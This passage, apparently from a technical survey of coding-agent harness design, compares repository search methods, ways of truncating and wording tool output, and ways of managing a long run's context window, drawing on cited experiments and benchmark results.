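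Recall does not account for wrong suggestions. Precision, the share of suggestions that are correct, is 40% for the five files above. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 57%.

### Text search and file patterns

A text search with `grep` or the faster `ripgrep` needs no index. It reads the files on every query and returns each matching line with its path and line number. A file pattern such as `test_*.py` returns file names instead. Both methods work on code in any language, even if it doesn't compile, and the results are never out of date. Eight of the 13 coding agents in *Inside the Scaffold* rely on this kind of search.

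Searching a repository adds overhead mainly through the text it returns and the turns the agent takes to refine its queries. Chen and colleagues limit each search to 50 matches and each file read to 200 lines. *CodeScout* (2026), a search agent that works through a shell, has instructions to check a file's length before reading it in 100-line pieces and to run at most five commands in parallel.

Text search fails if the agent guesses a word that isn't in the code, such as `oauth2`, and works badly if the word appears in too many places. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call to particular functions. With `grep`, 76% of the calls it listed in the Python library `requests` were real. For the function `parseAccept` in the web framework `hono`, only 7% were, because the same text also occurs in comments, strings and similar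 names.

### Keyword scores and embeddings

A ranked search accepts a whole bug report or question and returns the best matches in order. BM25, the usual keyword method, first builds an index of how often each word occurs in each document, which can be a file or a piece of one. It then scores document D for query Q as

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × L))

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f is the number of times t occurs in D, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. IDF(t) is higher for words that occur in fewer documents, so one rare name can outweigh many common words. The constants k₁ and b limit the effect of repetition and document length.

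An embedding search uses a neural network to turn each piece of code into a vector, a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar vectors. It turns the query into a vector too and returns the pieces whose vectors are closest. The search can therefore find `is_leap` from a query about "wrong results for century years", even though the two share no words.

*Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha et al., 2026) describes colgrep, a semantic search tool for code. Colgrep divides source files into functions, classes and other blocks, and uses a neural network to compute a vector for each token in a block. To score a block against a query, it finds the most similar token in the block for each query token and adds up the similarities. It returns ten results by default, each with a file name, a line range and a short snippet. The network has to process the whole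 repository before the first search, and the index has to be updated after edits.

Small differences in wording can change which search method ranks the correct file first. Xue and colleagues give two descriptions of the same change to the data library pandas. With "DataFrame.reset_index does not accept a tuple for the 'names' parameter", followed by a remark about the documentation, BM25 ranked the correct file first and embeddings ranked it seventh. With the original title, which began with "DOC" and ended with "as docs state", embeddings ranked the correct file first, while BM25 ranked it eighth and put a documentation file first.

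Xue and colleagues tried about 30 ways of predicting whether BM25 or embeddings would suit a query, and none clearly beat always combining the two. They combined them with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each file by its rank in both lists. They measured the results with nDCG@10. For a query with one correct file, this is 1 if the file is ranked first and 1/log₂(r + 1) if it is at rank r, up to rank 10. On 539 held-out queries, BM25 scored 0.432, embeddings 0.533 and the combination 0.551.

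*RepoNav* (2026) points out that a flat, ranked list of snippets does little to help an agent choose between several functions in the right file.

### Syntax trees and code graphs

A parser can turn source code into a syntax tree, which records where each class and function begins and ends. An agent can then request the method `process` in the class `Order` and receive its definition without every other place that mentions it. Building an index of these definitions takes little compute, but the agent has to know the name to look up.

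AutoCodeRover, an early agent of this kind, also used fault localisation, which ranks code by how strongly its execution is associated with test failures. The method requires a failing test, which many bug reports don't include. Agentless used a fixed sequence of steps instead of an agent loop. It narrowed the search from files to smaller pieces of code, wrote a repair and then validated it.

A code graph records the relationships between pieces of code. Its nodes are files, classes and functions, and its edges show which of these contain, import, call or inherit from others. Querying a node returns its neighbours, such as a function's callers. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LocAgent gives a model tools for searching such a graph and that RepoGraph adds one to existing agents. Aider uses a graph to choose which function signatures to include in a short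 map of the project.

In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), building a graph of the code took 6.8 seconds for a project of 73,000 lines and 133.4 seconds for Django, which has 367,000 lines. The graph misses calls whose targets are determined only at run time. Widely used helper functions can also lead the agent away from the bug.

Agents may also ignore a graph tool. In a pilot on 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues found that the agent rarely used one and mostly used `grep`. They therefore wrote the graph into the source files as comments above each function, such as `# used by: fetch, lang_stats`, so that ordinary text searches would find them. *LARGER* (2026) also delivers graph information through text search.

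Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1-codex to trace a bug in the plotting library matplotlib with and without these comments. A grid of plots had the wrong tick labels, and the fix belonged in `Grid.__init__` and `Grid.set_label_mode`.

With plain text search, the agent first reached `_tick_only`, a private helper. It then searched for "Grid \_\_init\_\_", got 47 matches and missed the right class. It located one function and used 252,000 input tokens and 8,800 output tokens.

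With the graph comments, the agent could read that the code belonged to `Grid` and that the two target functions used it, so it went directly to those functions without searching for the class name. It located six functions with 26.7% fewer tool calls, using 207,000 input tokens and 12,400 output tokens.

Results varied widely in other traces. For a bug in SymPy, the comments reduced the number of tool calls from 34 to 20 and input tokens from 1.23 million to 1.03 million. For a bug in Django, input tokens rose from 222,000 to 443,000. Across 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the average number of tool calls fell only from 35.3 to 33.7, while input tokens rose by 9.9%. The share of tasks where the first five functions included every correct one rose from 83.2% to 85.4%, or about six tasks.

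Better localisation led to more repairs. Lin and colleagues took 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for which the two versions had returned different functions, and gave each version's list to the same repair agent. The agent fixed 38 bugs with the plain-search list and 48 with the other, including the same 38.

### Language servers

Besides checking edits, a language server can find where a name in a project is defined and where it is used. Code editors already use these servers through the Language Server Protocol, a standard that Microsoft introduced. *SWE-Master* (2026) makes them available to an agent as a tool. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) contrasts the exact locations that language servers return with the lines of text that `grep` returns. For example, a language server can distinguish a call to `parseAccept` from a comment that mentions it.

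In Xu's test on the `requests` library, the precision of Opus 4.8's list of calls rose from 76% with `grep` to 100% with a language server. The model still found only about two thirds of the real calls, as before, and used 19% more tokens. The server returned only locations, so the model had to open the files to read the code.

The server also needs time to build its index, and an agent that queries it too early gets an incomplete answer with no warning. When Xu asked a server for the uses of a function straight away, it returned one result, but after Xu had opened every source file, it returned 14. This preparation took about 15 seconds per run in a project of only 19 files.

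The language server made little difference when Opus 4.8 searched for the file to change. Opus 4.8 found the right files in every attempt with either tool, used 6% more tokens with the language server, and never used it when both were available. Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more tokens with the language server, while the weaker Haiku 4.5 used 26% fewer.

Xu also had agents rename functions across several files. All the attempts with `grep` succeeded, compared with 67% of those with the language server, or 83% when the server also returned the surrounding lines. One name the server missed was in a comment, which doesn't count as a use of the function. These tests had only five or six tasks each, with two or three attempts per task, so the percentages are rough.

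### A separate agent for searching

A search subagent explores the repository and returns only a list of locations, which keeps failed searches and irrelevant files out of the main agent's context. The subagents in Bui's OpenDev have a restricted set of tools.

Chen and colleagues trained CodeGrep, a model with 14 billion parameters, to find relevant code in a repository without an index. In each turn, it can make up to eight text searches, file-pattern searches or file reads at once. After at most four turns, it returns a list of files, which the harness puts in the main agent's prompt.

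For the Django bug described earlier, the list had three files, including the right one. The same main agent opened the right file on its sixth action, found the class with `grep` and produced a working patch. The run took 15 actions and 307,000 tokens, instead of 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens.

The average benefit was much smaller. With CodeGrep, the main agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25.8% to 27.0%, or six more tasks out of 500. On the 96 tasks it solved both with and without CodeGrep, it used 15% fewer tokens with CodeGrep. An evaluation should add the search agent's own tokens to the total and use the same search agent for every model.

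A poor list of files can do harm, because the main agent has to read and rule out the irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues also put BM25's top two files in the prompt. The success rate fell slightly, to 25.2%, and the tokens per solved task rose by 21%. In a separate test of the search methods, 37.5% of BM25's suggestions were relevant, compared with 67.7% of CodeGrep's.

### Experiments that change only the search tool

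Bellam (2026) ran the most careful comparison in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance. Nine open models attempted each of 500 SWE-bench tasks five times with each set of tools. Every set included `grep`, file reading and directory listing. For five of the models, the table shows how often the first ten answers included every correct function, and how many percentage points each addition to the tools gained.

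| Model | `grep` only | With embeddings | With a code graph | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | +10.0 | +2.3 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | +10.4 | +7.8 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | +3.7 | +2.8 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | +3.2 | +1.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8% | +5.6 | +3.2 | +6.6 |

Embeddings produced most of the gain, and for most models the graph added nothing measurable. In a placebo condition, the extra tools looked the same but returned random code from the repository. Eight of the nine models did better with the real tools than with the placebo, so the information the tools returned mattered, not just having more tools. Two small models did worse with the random results than with `grep` alone.

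The gains shrank with model size because the larger models needed less help. With `grep` alone, the tool output included all the correct code in 63% of Qwen3-32B's attempts, compared with 27% of Qwen3-1.7B's. But small models often failed to use what they found. Bellam placed the correct definitions in the first search result and estimated that this turned a miss into a success 9% of the time for the 1.7B model, 24% for the 4B model and 40% for the 32B model.

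The gain from the extra search commands also depended on the rest of the interface. It rose to 10.2 points when Bellam gave the 32B model a single shell tool instead of separate search and reading tools. Without the extra commands, the model found the correct code less often with the shell than with the separate tools, so it had more room to improve.

Lasbordes and colleagues trained small models to search with either `grep` or colgrep, an embedding-based tool made by a company that employs some of the researchers. On SWE-bench Lite, the trained Qwen3-1.7B had a file-level F1 of 67.3% with colgrep and 63.8% with `grep`. Its function-level F1 was 9.5% with colgrep and 25.1% with `grep`. A small agent may therefore find files better by searching embeddings and functions better by matching exact text.

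### Does a strong model still need an index?

The case for plain text search is that a strong model can replace much of what an index does by guessing likely names, reading the results and trying again. Xue and colleagues tested part of this idea by having a language model add probable identifiers to each query before a BM25 search. On queries from SWE-bench Verified, this raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.498 to 0.613, above the 0.532 for embeddings.

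A further experiment compared four kinds of search on 96 tasks, using an agent with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent edited exactly the right set of files in 13.5% of tasks with a plain shell, 16.7% with BM25, 14.6% with embeddings and 17.7% with a program that chose between BM25 and embeddings. None of the differences was statistically significant. On a subset of 30 tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the model.

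An earlier version of this experiment favoured the shell because agents could find the finished fix in the project's version history. After Xue and colleagues removed the later history and blocked network access, the rate with the shell on the 30 tasks fell from 33.3% to 13.3%, while the rate with BM25 stayed at 16.7%. Anyone comparing search tools has to remove the later history first.

Text search appears to do even better in Lin and colleagues' comparison with a code graph. A `grep`-based agent with GPT-5.1-codex found every correct function in its first five answers on 83.2% of tasks, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent, which uses the graph. But the two agents differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the graph alone.

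Bhola and colleagues provide the best evidence that an index helps a strong model. They tested their own coding agent, SuperCoder, with and without an index that combined keywords, embeddings and a call graph, and kept everything else the same. On 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, the index raised the agent's success rate with Claude Opus 4.7 from 41.9% to 50.4%. The agent reached a correct file among its first five in 84.5% of attempts, up from 44.3%, and the cost per solved task fell from $2.84 to $2.30.

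Much of that improvement may reflect how poorly SuperCoder searched without its index. OpenCode, which used the same model and had no index, reached a correct file among its first five in 75.3% of attempts and solved 45.3% of tasks. SuperCoder's lead over OpenCode was not statistically significant on either measure. An index can improve a particular agent, but there is little evidence that indexing beats good text search with a strong model.

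Embeddings are most clearly worth adding when issue text is vague. For each query, Xue and colleagues found the rarest word it shared with the correct file, then grouped the queries by how common that word was. Embeddings beat BM25 by 0.125 on nDCG@10 in the quarter where the word was most common, but trailed it by 0.046 in the quarter where it was rarest. If issues usually quote an error message or a function name, that text is an easy starting point for text search.

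The effect of programming language is less consistent. Lasbordes and colleagues trained small models only on Python and tested them on seven other languages. File-level F1 was lower than with training on several languages, by 2.1 points with colgrep and 14.9 with `grep`. In *SpIDER* (2025), which combines embeddings with a code graph, keyword matching did better on JavaScript and worse on Python, Java and TypeScript. Xu found that ambiguous names explained the benefit of a language server better than the programming language did. The server helped in one TypeScript project with many ambiguous names but made no difference in another with distinctive names.

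Repository size alone does not justify an index. Xue and colleagues found no clear effect of repository size on how far embeddings outperformed BM25. The number of files in the fix may matter more. In Bhola and colleagues' experiment, the index improved localisation most when the fix involved three or more files, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Most published tests also use well-known projects, where a model may remember names that it would have to search for in less familiar ones.

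For an evaluation of strong models, text search, file patterns and a tool for reading part of a file are a sensible default. They need no preparation and cannot go out of date when the agent edits the code. Embedding search is worth testing if the models are small or the task descriptions rarely use the code's own names. A language server suits tasks that require finding every use of an ambiguous name, as long as its index is ready and the agent can still use text search for comments and strings.

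The harness should record when the agent first opened a correct file and which files the agent finally edited, whichever tools it has. An agent that never opened a correct file may need better search. If it opened one but then edited the wrong file, more search results are unlikely to help.

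## Truncating and wording tool output

A test run or a broad search can print far more than the agent needs, and the harness resends all of it on each later turn. Most harnesses therefore truncate long output to a size limit before it reaches the model. This may remove a line the agent needs, and if nothing marks the gap, the agent may treat the remaining text as complete.

### Five ways to cut one log

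Suppose a command in the leap-year project installs packages, runs the tests and then builds the documentation. It prints 3,000 lines, or 180,000 characters. Line 1,500 explains what went wrong:

```
E   AssertionError: days_in_month(1900, 2) returned 29, expected 28
```

The last line is just `1 of 3 steps failed`. With a limit of 10,000 characters, about 166 lines fit.

| Method | What the agent receives | Line 1,500 included? |
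|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | Messages about package installation | No |
| Keep the end | Documentation warnings and the note that a step failed | No |
| Keep both ends | 83 lines of each | No |
| Save everything to a file | A short preview and the file's path | After one more command |
| Select lines with a small model | The lines that the small model picks | If it picks well |

When truncating tool output, it makes sense to keep the start of ranked search results, where the best matches come first, and the end of most test logs, which finish with a summary. A harness that can't identify the type of output should keep both ends, although this still loses the middle.

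*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) prints its harness's output template, which returns the exit code and shows up to 10,000 characters of output in full. For longer output, the template shows a warning, the first 5,000 characters, the number of characters removed (170,000 for this log) and the last 5,000 characters. The warning suggests `head`, `tail`, `sed` or a narrower search pattern. The template doesn't offer a saved copy of the full output, so the agent would have to rerun the command to reach line 1,500.

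With a saved copy, the agent can find the line in about a second by running `grep -n "Error" /tmp/run-7.log`. This takes one more turn but avoids rerunning the tests.

### Limits in current harnesses

The limits vary widely. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) gives SWE-agent's default as 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) surveys the code of seven agent frameworks, one of which, langchain-core, cuts tool output to its first 500 characters.

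*Execution Environment*, an unofficial guide, lists a default output limit of 30,000 characters for Claude Code's shell tool and a maximum of 150,000. According to the settings list in *Environment variables*, the tool removes the middle of longer output.

| Harness or framework | Limit in characters | What remains of longer output |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Code, shell tool | 30,000 | Both ends |
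| smolagents | 20,000 | Both ends |
| Live-SWE-agent | 10,000 | 5,000 characters from each end |
| OpenDev | 8,000 | A 500-character preview and a file path |
| langchain-core | 500 | The start |

Codex counts tokens instead, and OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows a limit of 12,000 per tool output. When Codex runs tools from code, the model can set the limit for each call, and the default is 10,000 tokens, according to *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results*, a change to Codex's source code.

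There is little evidence on which limit works best. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared the 100,000-byte default of another harness, deepagents, with a 30,000-byte limit, but the result was inconclusive.

### How often output is too long

Kumar measured 600 published trajectories from two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each run with two open models, Qwen3.5-122B and Minimax-M2.5. The median observation was between 118 and 286 tokens long, depending on the harness and model. Nine out of ten observations were shorter than about 1,300 tokens, but the longest had more than 33,000. A limit of 30,000 characters would therefore leave nearly all of them whole.

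Edit commands produced 51.8% of the observation tokens because they return the surrounding code after each change. Their output averaged 787 tokens, compared with 294 for reading files and running commands. Returning only a few lines around each change would be enough.

Truncation markers appeared in only 0.92% of observations (518 of 56,164), but in most trajectories (367 of 600). *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark that uses many real applications, found overlong outputs in about 15–35% of attempts, depending on the model. Most models succeeded less often in those attempts, though the tasks that produce long outputs may simply be harder.

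Kumar also found that when the harness added advice, such as narrowing the search with `grep -n`, the agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of 468 cases. With a bare marker, this happened in 44.0% of 50 cases. No agent repeated the identical command.

This comparison is observational, so the two kinds of notice may have followed different commands or come from different tools. The trajectories also don't show whether the agents recovered the missing text correctly. The published collection excludes attempts that reached the turn limit, so it would leave out agents that got stuck on a huge log. Advice is still worth including because it takes little effort to add.

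### What a cut costs the agent

Sehgal and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with an agent that looks for faults in recordings of Linux system activity. Its tools returned JSON, and the harness cut the text at a fixed length. Each cut broke the JSON and removed whatever came last. In one real case, the result held two lists of processes and containers. The cut version contained 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second, which contained the fault.

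The main test used faults that the agent could find in more than one way. When truncation removed only complete records, the agent named the culprit in 14 of 15 runs, using a median of 53 tool calls. When truncation cut the output at a fixed length, the agent was right in all 15 runs but needed 68 calls. When Sehgal and colleagues also reversed the order of the fields, it was again right in all 15 runs but needed 76 calls, 43% more than with complete records. The damage appeared only in the number of tool calls, so it would not have been visible from the success rate alone.

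Truncation is more dangerous when a fault has only one source of evidence. On a larger recording, the agent found such a fault in three of six runs with complete records and in none of five with the fixed-length cut. These runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but a tool that returns a list should still shorten it by dropping whole records and state how many it dropped. The context window also had room for more output. In 720 earlier runs with the fixed-length cut, the longest prompt filled 5.75% of it.

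Some tools return long lists in pages and let the agent request the next page. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, found no such requests in the logs of a program that passes tool results to coding agents. These logs come from a single deployment, and agents in the 2024 SWE-agent experiments stepped through every search result. Still, the logs and Kumar's figures together suggest that current agents are more likely to narrow a search than to request another page.

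Petrova and colleagues then gave five models shortened lists of files and asked which one contained the relevant code. Better ranking put the right file first in about 70% of the lists instead of 50%, yet no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 points. The models could find the file anywhere in the list. A designer with limited time should make sure the first page includes the right item before perfecting the order of the items.

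Saving the output to a file loses nothing, but the agent has to open the file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition the simulator's report went straight into the prompt, and in another the agent got a table of contents and could choose which parts to read. With the table of contents, three GPT models left the report unopened in 42–60% of attempts. They mostly read a smaller results file that they had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits.

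The extra digits led to wrong answers. For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750. To check that the form of delivery was responsible, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point in both conditions. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report in the prompt and 61.8% with the table of contents.

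The answer options often differed only in the last digit, so this habit led to many wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely skipped the report. Instructing the GPT models to round correctly didn't help, but instructing them to answer from the report did, as did putting the report in the prompt whenever it fitted within 100,000 characters. A harness should therefore save output to a file only when the output exceeds its length limit, and should name the file that holds the authoritative result.

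### Removing what the agent will not need

Truncating output by position doesn't account for what the agent is looking for. In *Squeez*, Kovács (2026) trained a small model (2 billion parameters) to take a query and a tool's output and return only the relevant lines, word for word. For the log above, the query might be "find the assertion that failed". On 618 test examples, the model returned 86% of the lines the agent needed while removing 92% of the text. Keeping the first 10% of the lines preserved only 14% of the needed ones, and keeping the last 10% preserved 5%.

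These figures are a reason for caution about truncating output by position, although many of the examples were source files, where the important code could be anywhere. The selecting model also makes mistakes. When an output contained nothing relevant, it correctly returned nothing 80% of the time and returned unrelated lines otherwise. Larger models without the training sometimes chose a plausible but wrong error from the same log. Kovács did not test whether agents complete more tasks with this filter, or whether they use extra turns to recover what it removed.

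Truncating tool output looks likely to save many tokens. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that agents later used only 27% of the tokens in tool outputs. They counted a line as used if the agent afterwards referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. This misses lines that influenced a decision but were never referred to, such as a list of passing tests that let the agent move on.

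Useless lines are also much easier to identify afterwards than when they arrive. Park and colleagues found that using a model to predict which lines would be useless cost more than it saved. They settled for mechanical changes, such as removing blank space and replacing lines that repeat an earlier output with a pointer to it. These changes shortened outputs by 14% on average and reduced the cost of 100 coding tasks by 5%. The case for using a model to select lines is even weaker in an evaluation, because the model's choices would affect the score. The next section covers removing outputs from earlier turns.

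### When the wording misleads

A short, intact observation can still be misleading. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. For the year 1920, its search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" when the archive had 4,772 matches, because it returned at most 20. Another tool reported that it had searched a document's full text when it had stopped after a million characters.

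Jeffries wrote two versions of the output for each of 40 tool calls, a faulty one and one that included the missing facts. For 1920, the fuller version began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". For every call, the models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a question five times from each version, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table shows how often the answers made a claim that the evidence did not support. It excludes the eight calls that Jeffries used to refine the grading.

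| What the faulty wording left out | Faulty wording | Fuller wording | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How much the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | −92 |
| The total number of matches | 62% | 0% | −62 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | −80 |
| What kind of identifier a number was | 100% | 94% | −6 |

The fuller wording also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word is absent from the document, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions. The agents also had to answer from a single output, whereas in practice they could have searched again. Because the calls came from known faults, the percentages don't show how common such errors are.

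Identifiers were the exception, because better wording did not stop agents from confusing them. The archive numbered documents and scanned pages separately, and nearly every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan. When users asked for a scan number, the agents gave them the document number, even if the output labelled it `[doc:1064]`. If the scan tool accepts only identifiers such as `scan-1064`, it can reject a document number instead of returning the wrong page.

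The same wording misled models acting as verifiers. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and had three models judge whether the tool output supported it. For the first three kinds of error, they accepted the false answer all 90 times with the faulty wording and rejected it all 90 times with the fuller wording. When a model grades the trajectory in an evaluation, it reads the same misleading text as the agent. In a further test on 46 false answers from the agents, the verifiers rejected every one only when they had the missing facts and had to judge whether the answer was correct, rather than whether the tool output supported it.

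Jeffries also used coding agents to look for such faults in other software. In Hermes, they found a search tool that cuts matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. Designers can run a similar check by calling each tool with a case that exceeds its limits and comparing the output with what the code did.

### Empty results and errors

An empty observation can mean that a command worked, that a search found nothing or that the tool broke. The interface should distinguish these:

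```
Exit code 0. The command printed no output.

0 matches for "is_leap" in all 212 files under /project.

Search failed: /project/test does not exist. No files searched.
```

Exit codes are useful but can mislead. `grep` returns 1 when it finds nothing and 2 when something goes wrong, so a harness that labels every nonzero code as an error will mislabel an ordinary empty search. A pipeline such as `pytest | tail -50` can hide a failure, because bash by default reports the exit code of the last command, which is 0 even if tests failed. Setting bash's `pipefail` option fixes this.

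Error text needs its own truncation rule because the important part may be at the end. A Python error report, for example, lists the calls that led to the error before the error itself. Bui's OpenDev limits errors to 200 characters but puts the type of error first, which keeps the most useful part. It also sorts errors into six categories and adds advice for each. After a failed edit, for instance, it tells the model to read the file again and retry with the current content. It stops adding advice after three failed attempts so that the agent doesn't loop. Bui reports that specific advice worked much better than a general "try again" but gives no figures.

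Any advice in the tool output has to match the agent's tools. When OpenDev saves a long output to a file, it checks whether the agent can start a search subagent. If so, it suggests handing the file to one. Otherwise, it suggests searching the file in parts.

### What every observation should contain

For the 3,000-line log, a good observation would be:

```
FAILED: exit code 2. Output: 3,000 lines, 180,000 characters.
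Lines 84-2917 omitted. Full output: /tmp/run-7.log
To search it: grep -nE "FAILED|Error" /tmp/run-7.log

[lines 1-83]
[lines 2918-3000]
```

The header adds only a few dozen tokens, and it follows four rules:

- **State whether the action succeeded or failed**, even if it printed nothing.
- **Give the total**, such as the number of lines or matches, and how much the tool searched.
- **Mark what is missing** at the place where the gap occurs, and cut between lines or records.
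- **Give a command that retrieves the rest**, using tools that the agent has.

In an evaluation, the saved file should be inside the sandbox but outside the project, so it doesn't end up in the agent's submission. The suggested command should be the same for every task, so it doesn't give hints. The harness should also log each output's original length and whether the output was truncated, since a trajectory with only the shortened text can't show what the agent missed.

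## Keeping a long run within the context window

Truncation limits the size of each observation, but a long run of short observations can still exceed the context window. The harness then has to shorten the history or end the attempt. Many harnesses shorten it earlier to save money, but this can increase the cost instead. Model providers charge much less for text their servers have already processed, and shortening the history can mean that some of the remaining text has to be processed again at full price.

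### Masking, summarisation and recall

SWE-agent replaces older observations with a short placeholder, a method called observation masking. It suits coding agents because most of their history is tool output. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. Masking delays an overflow but can't rule it out, because the agent's reasoning and actions still accumulate.

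Summarisation uses a model to condense older turns. Each new summary incorporates the previous one, so the prompt can stay below a fixed size however long the run lasts. Summarising requires an extra model call and loses any detail the summary omits.

External storage with recall saves the removed text outside the prompt and gives the agent a tool to fetch it. The placeholder then includes an identifier:

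```
[Output removed: 212 lines. Call recall_event(41) to see it, or rerun the command.]
```

Without a recall tool, an agent can often recover removed text by rereading the file it came from, unless the file has since changed. *ReFold* (2026) measured four methods without recall and found that they permanently removed 17–48% of all observation tokens, depending on the method.

### A staged method with two thresholds

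Fan and colleagues combined all three methods in the harness they used to compare tools with a plain shell. The lower threshold is 60% of the usable window and the upper one is 85%. With a usable window of 100,000 tokens, the harness does the following after each turn:

1. It adds the new reasoning, action and observation to the history. If the agent called the recall tool, it also adds the stored text.
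2. It sets aside the parts that it never shortens. These are the instructions and task at the start, and the latest turns up to about 30,000 tokens (always at least two turns). Everything in between is the middle region.
3. If the history has reached 60,000 tokens, it saves each bulky observation in the middle region to a file and leaves a placeholder.
4. If the history is still at 85,000 tokens or more, it has the model summarise the oldest part of the middle region. The summary replaces those turns.

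Masking comes first because it needs no model call. The model then writes a summary under fixed headings, such as the goal, files touched, errors and next step. It is instructed to keep exact paths, function names and error messages.

Fan and colleagues compared this method with masking alone, masking with recall, summaries alone and no management, where an attempt ends once it overflows the window. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified for the largest of their four models, Nemotron-3 550B.

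| Window (tokens) | No management | Masking | Masking and recall | Summaries | Staged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 6.4% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| 64,000 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| 96,000 | 51.0% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 128,000 | 59.8% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

Across all four models, the average gain over no context management fell as the window grew, from 35.7 points with the smallest window to 15.9, 5.5 and then 2.7 points with the largest. On Terminal-Bench, it fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

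Most of the gain from managing context came from preventing overflow. On SWE-bench Verified, overflow ended 78.7% of attempts without context management at a window of 32,000 tokens and 8.7% at 128,000, while no attempt with it overflowed. With the smallest window, unmanaged attempts typically lasted 20–30 turns, and most ended while the agent was still looking for the code to change. Using some method of context management mattered much more than which method was used. The staged method had the lowest average cost at every window size, but only at prices that ignore caching.

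Agents almost never recalled stored observations. With the largest window, they made an average of 0.007 recall calls per task. Masking with recall beat masking alone in 15 of 32 comparisons and lost in 14. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, used recall most. On Terminal-Bench at 32,000 tokens, it made 4.3 recall calls per task and solved three fewer tasks than with masking alone. Agents may have avoided the recall tool because they read in its description that they could often reread the file or rerun the command instead.

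Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar pattern with a gentler method. Once the prompt fills half the context window, the harness keeps the four newest tool results whole and shortens the rest, cutting more from older results but keeping the beginning and end of each. The same treatment also includes reminders to change approach when the agent repeats a failing command or keeps reading without editing, and it corrects or blocks a few kinds of faulty command.

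The main test used Qwen3.6-35B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the treatment raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. With 43,008 tokens, the number rose from 76 to 87. With 262,144 tokens, the model solved 102 tasks without the treatment and 101 with it. The treatment also helped three other models solve more tasks with the smallest window.

Lewis did not test the shortened results and the reminders separately, so these gains can be attributed only to the combined treatment. At 20,480 tokens, the treated agents also took 6,517 turns in total, compared with 3,280 for the untreated agents, many of which had run out of context.

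Both experiments deliberately used a small context window. Current models accept up to a million tokens, as Park and colleagues note, so overflow is mainly a problem for small local models and very long tasks.

### Masking compared with summaries

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summarisation in SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Masking kept the latest ten observations. Summarisation also kept ten turns and condensed 21 at a time, so the first summary came after 31 turns. The table shows success rates, with the cost per task in brackets. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before each action.

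| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

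Masking roughly halved the cost in every configuration except Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose median run lasted only 15 turns and left little to mask. In the first four rows, masking and summaries had similar success rates, and neither differed significantly from keeping the full history. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking solved significantly fewer tasks under both methods, 20 fewer with masking and 45 fewer with summaries. A method that is harmless for one model therefore needs to be tested again on others.

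Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini with thinking turned off averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. When they added criticism of the agent's progress to the summaries, runs became even longer and the agent solved no more tasks.

The right number of observations to keep depends on the harness. Ten worked best in SWE-agent, but the same setting sharply lowered the success rate in OpenHands. Masking matched summaries there only after the researchers raised the number to 58. They think this is because OpenHands leaves failed retries in the history, so ten observations cover less useful work.

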